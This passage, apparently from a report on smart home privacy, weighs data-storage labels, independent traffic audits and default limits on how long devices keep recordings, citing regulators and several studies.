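Kqiku and Reinhardt recommend that labels display storage information prominently. This would be cheaper than redesigning devices and would leave the choice to buyers. Their review of earlier work supports keeping the design simple without cutting too much detail. Labels with a moderate or high level of detail helped people compare devices, while very short ones confused them. But many labels give dozens of facts equal prominence, so buyers have to work out which ones matter.

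Governments already back some labels for smart devices. Singapore introduced one in 2020, and the US Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark in 2024. Both focus on security, but a secure device can still send every recording to its maker. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the American scheme, withdrew in December 2025.

A device labeled "local storage" could still upload previews or transcripts, so labels would be more useful if they listed processing, storage and access separately. Experiments suggest that labels affect what people say they would buy, but there is much less evidence about real purchases. Companies may get their labels wrong, so someone has to check them.

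### Independent audits

Auditors can check what a device does instead of relying on its maker's description. Kqiku and Reinhardt cite a study in which Hudig and colleagues analysed network traffic from 43 smart home and other connected products to see where the data went. Hudig and colleagues also tested whether companies gave people access to their data, as the GDPR requires. Auditors could also use the deletion test that Chung and Badhe propose.

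Audits have found problems, including flaws in Google's protected servers, and an outside researcher revealed eufy's uploads. But when traffic is encrypted, an auditor may be able to see where data went but not what they were. A software update can also make the results out of date within a week. If the manufacturer hires the auditor and sets the scope, important parts may go unexamined. Regular tests of devices bought in ordinary shops would address some of these weaknesses, but small makers would struggle if they had to pay for them.

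### Limiting how long companies keep recordings

Default retention limits would protect people who never open the settings menu, because deleted recordings can't be stolen, reused or given to the police. The EDPB objects to keeping voice data until a user asks for deletion, and COPPA already bans indefinite storage of children's data. EDRi wants short retention periods when companies collect device data for security or audience measurement without consent.

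People sometimes need old recordings, though. A camera that deletes footage after five days won't help someone who returns from a two-week holiday to find a bicycle missing. An assistant that remembers a family's preferences also needs to keep some information for much longer than a single request. A sensible default could therefore delete recordings quickly while letting users save particular clips and memories. That default would need to cover transcripts and summaries as well as audio and video.

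There is little direct evidence on how well such limits work for home devices. As Nancy Guthrie's doorbell footage showed, a recording can still exist after a short stated retention period has ended.
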